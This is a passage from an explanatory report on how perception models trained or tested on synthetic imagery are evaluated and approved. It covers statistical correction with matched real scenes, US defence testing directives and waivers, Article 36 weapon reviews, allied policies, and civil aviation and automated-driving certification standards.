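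estimated real accuracy = (average of F over many synthetic scenes) + (average of Y − F over the matched scenes)

Suppose a model is right on 93% of 10,000 synthetic scenes. On 100 matched scenes, it is right on 94 of the synthetic images and 90 of the real ones, a gap of 4 percentage points. Its estimated accuracy on real images is 93 − 4 = 89%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, as long as the matched scenes are a random sample of the same conditions as the synthetic ones. It also protects against the extreme common-cause failure, in which the model gets every synthetic image right because the test repeats the training set's faults. In that case F is always 1, the synthetic terms cancel, and the estimate is the average of Y.

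Whether the synthetic scenes add any precision depends on the correlation ρ between Y and F. With n matched scenes and a very large number of synthetic ones,

standard error = √[(σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F) / n]

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of Y and F. If the model is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, each standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. With 100 real scenes alone, the standard error is 0.3/√100, or 3.0 percentage points. The combined estimate does better or worse than that depending on ρ:

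| Correlation ρ | Of 10 errors on real images, how many recur on the synthetic copy | Standard error, combined | Standard error, best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.95 | 9.6 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

At a correlation of 0.8, the combination is as precise as a test on about 250 real scenes. Below 0.5, it is less precise than using the real scenes alone, because the synthetic results add more noise than information. The last column multiplies the synthetic terms by ρσ_Y/σ_F, which reduces their influence when the correlation is weak. The tester has to estimate that weight from the same few matched scenes, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

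Statisticians developed the general method, prediction-powered inference, to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, for instance in classifying galaxies. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robot arms that pick up objects, using confidence intervals that hold for small samples. The experiments matched 60 real trials with simulated ones and added up to 2,100 more simulations. Where the correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%, and at 0.59 by more than 20%. In a third experiment the correlation was −0.05, and simulation didn't help. All three used the same robot and simulator, so a good correlation on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a good correlation on another.

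Their guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects resemble the real ones. This holds only approximately, because the team's roughly 120 real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from a separate online collection.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the real samples needed for driving tests. With 138 matched real samples and 781 simulated ones, its estimate of how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections was as precise as one from 807 real samples. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, probably because the simulator reconstructed its scenes from recordings of drives, which a developer can't do for a vehicle that nobody has recorded.

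None of these studies measured the correlation for images of military vehicles. SAMPLE's pairs of real and simulated radar images would let researchers measure it for the vehicles it contains.

The method is least useful for showing that errors are very rare. Suppose a sonar classifier gives the same answer on all 28 real images of cylinders and their synthetic copies. By the rule for tests without errors, its answers on real and synthetic images could still differ for up to 10% of cylinders, so the real miss rate could be 10 points above the synthetic one, even after a million synthetic tests. Without real images of the target, testers can't compute a correction. If they use one from another vehicle, they have to assume that the simulator's errors are the same for both.

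## Defence testing and approval

In the United States, a perception model's intended military use determines which officials must approve it and what evidence they must see. The same network can need much stricter approval for use in a missile than in an analyst's software. Within limits set by Acts of Congress, the Department of Defense issues directives and manuals, which bind its staff until it changes or waives them, and guidebooks, which are only advisory.

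### Which systems need senior review

The main binding rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software that finds, identifies and points out potential targets can be part of a semi-autonomous system if an operator still selects which ones to engage.

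An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

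The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised systems that target only objects, not people, when they defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming a drone.

In the Maven Smart System (MSS), a person selects the target, so the image models need no senior review. If a manufacturer put the same detector into a drone that selected its own targets, the drone would need both senior approvals. The evidence about the detector could be identical in the two cases, including its miss rate on a launcher that appeared in its training data only as renderings.

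CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date, because software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets now does much of what the directive associates with the weapon. It proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

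The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, a person can do this without manual control, by assessing the environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. That person relies heavily on the test results for the weapon's model, because nobody will check the model's individual detections.

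Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. The directive requires verification, validation and realistic testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and further testing when a system changes. But it sets no maximum error rate and has no rule on synthetic training images. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive also has no testing protocols specific to AI.

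### What operational testers must do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets more detailed rules for operational and live-fire testing. In operational testing, an independent agency checks whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual binds every part of the department that buys AI-enabled systems.

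The manual focuses on supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. A tank classifier trained on images from a diffusion model is still a supervised classifier, so the manual should apply to it. The large language model in MSS is outside the manual's scope.

The manual divides a model's data into four sets:

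| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it | Real or synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Developers, with access for testers | "real data, synthetic data, or both" |
| Validation | Tuning the model's settings | Developers, with access for testers | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers | May come from the same population as the training data |
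| Independent test | Measuring performance in the intended use | Testers only | Real, synthetic or both |

The independent test set must not share any "common instance" with the other three. This rule prevents developers and testers from using the same images, but not the same renderer. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on renderings of a launcher, and the testers make new renderings with the same software and 3D model and keep them secret. The new set would satisfy the rule, but if the 3D model had the wrong hull length, the error would appear in both sets.

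Other provisions give a careful reviewer grounds to reject such a test. The independent set must be operationally representative and include examples unlike the training data. Test plans must explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data, such as where each came from, and must "clearly define real and synthetic data included at the time of test". Simulations that complement live data must also go through the accreditation described in the previous section. However, the manual covers synthetic data and simulation in separate paragraphs, so a programme could argue that generated images are data and need no accreditation.

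The programme manager must give testers the information they need to find weak spots, including access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. The test strategy must include a data card, which records how a dataset was collected and processed, and a model card, which records a model's capabilities and limits. Test agencies are also meant to help shape contracts so that the government obtains the developer's datasets, trained weights and training settings. Without those terms, testers might never learn that the training data contained only rendered images of one class of vehicle.

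Evaluation must include testing the model as part of the complete system, but it "may include" testing the model on its own. In a hypothetical trial, crews using a detector and radio intercepts find 18 of 20 launchers. The system's success rate would be 90% even if the detector found only nine of them. If the enemy then stopped transmitting, the crews would depend on a detector that misses more than half the launchers.

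The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall but sets no pass mark for them. As a buyer, Special Operations Command set its own requirement of more than 85% for precision, recall and F1. Testers must define what makes their test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place of use. Zenith and colleagues found, using satellite and drone images, that such scores can change with the network used to compute them.

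The Department of Defense also allows for changes in models. Training twice on the same data can produce different models, as D'Amour and colleagues found, and planners must take this into account. Test plans must state when and how often developers will retrain the model and what new testing will follow. Once the model is in service, testers must support monitoring, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and a way to return to an earlier version. The independent test set is supposed to grow until it covers the intended use "with statistical significance", which could take years for a rare launcher.

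The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the plans of programmes on its oversight list and decides on exceptions for them. Programmes not on the list answer to their own service or agency.

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code bars major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production before they complete realistic operational tests. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count, so a major missile programme cannot satisfy the statute with synthetic images alone. The statute does not specify how many of the targets in the field trial must be real enemy equipment, and testers often use stand-ins. Image models bought as software can also fall outside the definition of a major programme.

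### Guidebooks for developers' tests

Developmental testing happens earlier, while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice for this stage and explains why the traditional approach of comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, which also has a "complex dependence" on the training data. Test teams therefore cannot easily generalise from the cases they tested to other cases.

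The guidebook covers how to test "the datasets, the models trained using them, and the systems" that contain them, with sections on preparing training data and using simulation. It recommends bringing testers in early, when they can still influence which data developers collect. This is probably its most useful advice for synthetic imagery, because a tester who learns in the first month that there are no real photographs of one vehicle can request a flight to collect some, rather than just reporting the shortage at the end.

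It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. For an image classifier, such a proof typically shows that small pixel changes to a given image cannot alter the answer. A proof about a rendered tank covers only images very close to that rendering, so it guarantees nothing about images of real tanks that differ more.

The Pentagon's early 2025 guidebook left a fuller treatment of verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) for data and models to later editions, because the department was still developing its policies there. At that time the department had a mature procedure for accrediting a missile simulator, but much less for accrediting a set of training images. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025. Both are guidance, so a test team can depart from them without breaking a rule.

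### Accreditation of geospatial models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies US forces with intelligence from satellite and aerial images, runs its own process for approving models. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, announced the pilot in June 2024 as the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. Companies' computer-vision models now go through the process in about 90 days.

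NGA presented the pilot as a standard evaluation framework that would help officials manage risk when they adopt a model. The announcement included no pass mark and no rule on synthetic training images, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model trained on renderings faces extra questions. Unlike most testers, NGA holds large amounts of real imagery that companies have never seen. For vehicles that appear in its archives, it can test models independently on real images, which makes the origin of the training data much less important.

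Accreditation covers a model's fitness for geospatial work. It does not authorize a strike or replace operational testing of a weapon that uses the model. An accredited detector for satellite imagery could still fail on low-angle drone video.

### Waivers and a smaller test office

Since 2024, the department's written rules have changed less than its willingness and capacity to enforce them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the test director's office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

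Hegseth's AI strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute, including those on testing. How much this matters depends on the source of each rule:

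| Rule | Status | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4171, realistic tests for major programmes | Statute | Congress, by changing the law |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Binding policy | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Manual 5000.101, independent test sets and access to training data | Binding policy | The test director, for programmes on the oversight list, and in principle the board |
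| Testing guidebooks | Advice | Any test team |

The third row contains nearly everything that bears directly on synthetic imagery. If the board waived the manual for an image model, statutes might not require a secret test set or a record of which images were synthetic.

Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the law does not require an update if the department extends a waiver past that date, and they recommend adding this requirement.

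Section 1533 of the same act requires a standard assessment framework for the department's AI models by June 2027, covering performance standards, documentation and testing procedures. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research or testing. MSS should easily qualify. A detector built into a drone that one small unit flies might not, although it could be more dangerous if it failed. Congress set no thresholds for the framework, so its content is up to the department.

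*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on a national security memorandum that President Trump issued in June 2026. The memorandum gave the defence department 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. It also called for an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The 90 days ended in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December.

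### The defence bill

Both armed services committees tried to write AI rules into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The House committee approved its draft by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee finished its version six days later.

An amendment in the House draft, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, would extend the policy to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including those that develop targets. The policy would then cover models like those in MSS, which do not currently need senior review because a person selects the target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change" in the magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The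 draft would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The Senate draft would put the directive's existing review process into law and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system records its target-selection data and logic. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The test director's office would take on the added task of ensuring that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies, although the budget request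 would shrink the office.

Most of these provisions concern control of the weapon after fielding, and none of those described sets a rule for training images. The target-selection records and the incident repository could help indirectly. If analysts found that most recorded misses involved one type of vehicle, they could check whether that type appeared in the training set only as renderings. But the repository would contain few misses unless people later found the missed targets by other means.

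Writing the review into law would also stop a board that can waive only non-statutory rules from waiving it. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's own waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. They suggest that Congress could make a detailed statute expire after one or two years to keep it from becoming obsolete.

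By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A new text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December. It comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The new text reportedly meets the president's request for defence spending but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted (Carter, 2026, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*).

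The compromise has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, on a test and evaluation repository with regional test hubs, and on an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The autonomous-weapons language in the June drafts will be binding only if it is in the version that becomes law.

### The argument over speed

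The department argues for speed because the enemy changes quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Hegseth issued a directive in October 2026 to speed up counter-drone weapons, a spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was changing so fast. The memo targeted approval processes that had historically been slow, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). While a better detector is in review, soldiers under drone attack have to go without it.

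The same reasoning applies to targeting models, because the alternative to a new model is often an older, worse one. In an invented example, an enemy starts covering its tanks with metal sheds. On 28 independent photographs of such tanks, the fielded model detects the tank in 11 and a retrained model detects it in 23. The test is too small to show that the new model's recall is above 80%, but the difference between the models is more than three standard errors. Delaying the new model for months to measure its recall precisely would leave crews with one that misses most of the tanks.

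This argument is weaker for false alarms. The retrained model might also mark farm sheds as tanks, and 28 pictures of tanks provide no evidence about that. But testers can photograph thousands of farm buildings quickly. A fast track that required only a small test for misses but a large one for false alarms would add little delay and would protect civilians from the most likely new error.

Waiving rules also cannot produce missing evidence. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 independent images without a mistake, so a model that developers retrain every month would need 3,588 new images a year for one set of conditions. If the target is a hidden launcher, the shortage of photographs would delay the test even with minimal paperwork. The department can, however, remove the delay caused by signatures and duplicate reviews without knowing less about the model.

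Critics worry that formal compliance will replace real scrutiny. Writing in Small Wars Journal (2026), Tsotniashvili argues that putting Directive 3000.09 into law is necessary but insufficient, and wants details that would make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The military ethicist Jovana Davidovic argues in the same article that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome. With synthetic imagery, those decisions include which vehicles to model and which civilian look-alikes to leave out, and developers make them long before any operator uses the system. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the moves in Congress but find important gaps in how they would protect civilians.

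In section 1513 of the 2026 act, Congress requires the department to develop a security framework for AI systems. The framework must cover data poisoning (tampering with training data) and weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will do this rigorously without pressure from the committees, because its strategy includes the phrase "speed wins".

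### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the main treaty obligation. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty does not bind the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, but US policy requires a legal review of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 makes that review a condition of senior approval.

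The treaty does not specify what evidence the lawyers need, how they should weigh it or whether the state must publish the result, and no international body checks the reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a non-binding guide in 2006 that recommends looking at the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism.

For a perception model, the legal question is mainly whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military objective. That depends on the false-alarm rate in the area of use, and a lawyer can easily misread the engineers' figures. In the earlier example with one target per 1,000 vehicles, the model classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, but fewer than one in eleven of its alarms is a real target. A reviewer who saw only the 99% figure could approve a weapon that would mostly attack civilian vehicles if nobody checked its alarms.

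Synthetic tests add a further difficulty, because the lawyers usually have to accept the engineers' account of what the tests represent. If all the test images came from a renderer that includes no civilian lorries, the file would contain no false alarms on lorries. In a useful review, the lawyers would therefore ask which test images were real, which civilian objects they showed and who chose the images, none of which requires an understanding of diffusion models.

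It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that reads the article narrowly could review a missile but not the model that recommended its target. It is similarly unclear whether a retrained model needs a new review, since new weights can change the weapon's error rates without changing its hardware. Both problems are greatest for the models armed forces now use most, which support human analysts and are updated often.

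### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain is party to the Protocol, and lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews it requires. In November 2024 the ministry also published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. This part is mandatory direction that defence organisations must follow, although it is not legislation.

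JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. It covers a system's life from planning to use. Each of the main defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI across all its projects, whether or not they are weapons. The American manual has no equivalent role. JSP 936 does not specify how much evidence a project needs when real images are scarce. In March 2026 Thales UK was still calling for an accepted, rigorous way to assure synthetic data, which suggests that British suppliers had not found one in the rules.

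NATO does not approve its members' weapons, and its AI documents are political commitments. Its 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, each AI application should have a well-defined use, and allies should test it within that use throughout its life. In 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to turn the principles into practical checks. In the revised 2024 strategy, allies called for a network of test facilities across the alliance.

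The alliance bought a version of MSS for its own operational command in 2025, so the question is now practical. Detections from one ally's model could inform another ally's strike, but each state remains legally responsible for its own attacks. A commander would need to know whether the ally that approved the model had tested it on real images, and of which targets, but could not learn this from the national approval alone.

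Australia, also a party to the Protocol, has been unusually open about its procedures. In 2018 it described its Article 36 review process to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 it gave them a paper on its "system of control". The second paper describes controls at successive stages, from design and testing through training to rules of engagement and targeting decisions. A commander's restrictions on where or when to use the weapon may therefore limit the effects of a fault that testers miss.

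This layered approach can limit the harm from synthetic training data if testers tell commanders what they know. For example, if testers have real images of a target in summer but only renderings of it in snow, they could approve the model for summer and tell commanders that its performance in snow is unknown. Commanders could then require a second sensor to confirm any detection in snow. Neither Australian paper includes a rule on synthetic images, so this would depend on testers recording which images were real.

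## Certification in civil aviation and automated driving

Civil regulators are more formal than defence departments about linking evidence to the conditions in which a system may be used. They expect a developer to list the conditions in which a perception model will operate and to show that its training data cover them.

Civil aviation also has a shortage of real images, though a milder one than military targeting. Airlines will not fly jets badly off course in fog to collect runway images, so LARD, a public dataset for automatic landing, consists largely of views from Google Earth, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings. *LARD 2.0* (2026) adds images from other simulators and cites earlier work that found simulated data alone inadequate for training and validating navigation systems at complex airports.

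### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers certify ordinary aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to the requirement that calls for it and testing that the code meets that requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its behavior depends on its data and training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants developers to control data and training as strictly as they control code, which it calls learning assurance. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA sets numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance, but the agency can cite it in individual certification projects until binding rules exist. These parts bear most directly on synthetic images:

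| Clause | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the model's operating domain |
| DA-04 | Set requirements for the data's origin, labels, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence |
| C.3.1.3.1 | Fill gaps in the data, if needed, with altered copies or synthetic data |
| DM-07-4 | Trace every dataset to its source, including intermediate data, and make each processing step reproducible |
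| DM-07-5 | Keep the test set separate from the training and validation sets |

DM-07-5 adds that the test set should be "ideally collected from real data", with synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of safe flight. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate a slower simulation. The simulation supplies the correct answers for these models, so its output can serve as the whole test set. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers does not include a preference for real data and lets them build the independent test set entirely from synthetic images.

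Read strictly, the traceability clause would also require a record of the photographs used to tune a generator, so an assessor could check for the indirect test-set overlap described earlier.

Other objectives cover training. Developers should analyse how much the trained model changes when they alter the random starting weights or replace some training images. Sensitivity to such changes is the weakness that D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated. EASA also warns that developers may need a new test set if a poor test result leads them to change the data or the training settings.

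### Showing that data cover an operating domain

EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole aircraft system operates from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the model is designed. The ODD can be narrower, for example if the aircraft may land in heavier rain than the model can handle. It also includes parameters that matter only to the sensor, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The limit on one parameter can depend on another, so a model might need better visibility at night than by day.

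To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing this domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. In an invented example, the domain of a runway detector is divided into six ranges of distance, five of sideways angle, five of height, four of light and three of weather. This gives 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,800 boxes, so 36,000 images would put an average of 20 in each. If most of the images came from clear days, many of the boxes for rain at dusk would be empty, and the developer would know what to collect or simulate.

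This kind of count gives twenty renderings of a runway in rain at dusk the same weight as twenty photographs, even if the simulator draws wet tarmac wrongly. Developers who use synthetic data should therefore count real and synthetic images separately.

Besides covering every part of the domain, the data should be representative, meaning that it follows the distribution the model will meet in use. Standard statistical tests can compare distributions of altitude, time of day or brightness, but EASA concedes that this may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests adding methods that estimate the probability that a whole dataset belongs to the domain. A tester can check such a method without labels by confirming that it gives high values to data from inside the domain and low values to data from outside.

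*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to define operational design domains for aviation in terms of data. Definitions for driving are often looser, and according to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, many are too ambiguous for anyone to tell whether a training or test set represents real driving conditions. A reviewer cannot tell whether "urban roads in good weather" includes a wet street under a low sun.

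EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on the difference between the error measured during development and the error in use. Its paper gives a classic example:

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is the difference, N is the number of training images, d measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With d at one million, N at 100 million and δ at 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points, which is useless for certification. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks. It allows developers to derive a limit from a large test set instead, but this requires the sample sizes worked out earlier. The formula also assumes that the training images come from the same distribution as the images seen in use, which is not true of renderings.

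Finally, EASA wants the system to monitor itself in operation, detecting inputs from outside the ODD and recording data for later investigation. A landing aid that recognises unfamiliar weather can warn the pilots, who then land without it.

### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

None of this is a final rule yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, it sets detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) did not include a second proposal in the list of recent work it gave Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

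In June 2026 EASA released a third version of the concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026). EASA's scale runs from Level 0, automation with no link to decisions, to Level 3, advanced automation. Software that marks possible targets for an analyst resembles Level 1, assistance to a person. A drone that selects and attacks its own targets would be closer to advanced automation, for which EASA's guidance is still a draft.

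Industry is writing the matching technical standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International, which sets standards for aerospace and vehicles, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In early December EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

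August 2025 slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee on *ARP6983 / ED-324* describe a deliberately cautious first edition, covering only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. Developers set requirements for performance and data quality at the level of the whole system, and they must produce more evidence when a failure would have more serious effects. The slides have no separate rule for synthetic data.

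The most important restriction is that the draft standard does not cover software above level C. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Software whose failure could kill people normally has to meet level A or B, though an independent safeguard can lower the level required of an individual part. If a defence department adopted the standard with the same scale, the standard would not cover a model that could cause a deadly strike on its own.

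### Standards for road vehicles

In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle, and never identified her as a pedestrian. ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards like this one, in which no part has broken.

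The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual object on the road. They then change the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Clause 10 covers how to evaluate known scenarios, and clause 11 covers unknown ones. Developers may use simulation, among other methods, for both.

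Simulation is much stronger for known scenarios than for unknown ones. A simulator can combine known elements at random and reveal an interaction that nobody expected, such as a particular lorry colour against a particular sky. But it cannot produce an object that nobody put into it. Developers have to find such objects through road tests and reports from cars already on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Clause 11 sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which developers analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the dataset, build it, verify it against those requirements, validate it for the intended use and maintain it. The clause covers properties such as completeness, independence, representativeness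 and traceability, none of which depends on whether a camera or a renderer made the image. A rendered dataset would therefore need the same analysis, including of faults that only a renderer could introduce.

A newer document, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), describes general methods for checking such systems and contains no mandatory requirements.

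UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, requires the developer to write a safety case, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. It lists many topics that the case should address, including known pitfalls. The developer can use simulation as evidence, but must then also argue that the simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. Assessors check whether the argument is complete and well supported, but do not certify that the vehicle is safe.

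### The United Nations rules on automated driving

A safety case is also central to the rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. A parallel global technical regulation, put to the vote at the same session, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US regulator, NHTSA, requested public comment on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

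A summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties as running a safety management system, testing virtually, on tracks and on real roads, writing a safety case, and monitoring vehicles after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

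Simulation therefore counts as evidence only alongside physical tests and subject to the credibility rules described earlier. Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This modest requirement would be directly useful in military work, where the maker of a radar simulator would have to record, for instance, that it uses one clean hull per vehicle and no civilian lorries.

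These provisions concern simulation used for testing, so a company that used game-engine images only to train its pedestrian detector would have to justify them through the safety case and its own data management. The UN group is still working on AI itself and plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### One branch of a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. It also states the conditions under which each claim holds, and a good safety case records what would prove it wrong.

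Suppose a developer has trained a tank detector on rendered infrared images and claims in its assurance case that "the synthetic images represent infrared signatures at dusk". This claim is too vague to test. A testable version would name the vehicle (a T-72), the camera, the period (from 30 minutes before sunset to 90 minutes after), the season and the purpose (training a detector).

Dusk should have its own branch because sun-warmed steel and grass cool at different rates. A parked tank that is warmer than the grass in the afternoon can match it in the evening and later become cooler. As an invented example, suppose the simulator's estimate of the temperature difference is wrong by up to 2°C. In the afternoon the tank is 12°C warmer than the grass, so the error matters little. At dusk it is 1°C warmer, so the simulated difference could be anything from +3°C to −1°C, and the rendered tank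 could be darker than the grass when the real one is brighter. Evidence that the simulator works by day would therefore not support the claim about dusk.

The branch might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated tank cools like a real one | Temperature sensors on a real T-72 through several sunsets, after driving and after a day parked | The enemy's tanks carry different armour or paint |
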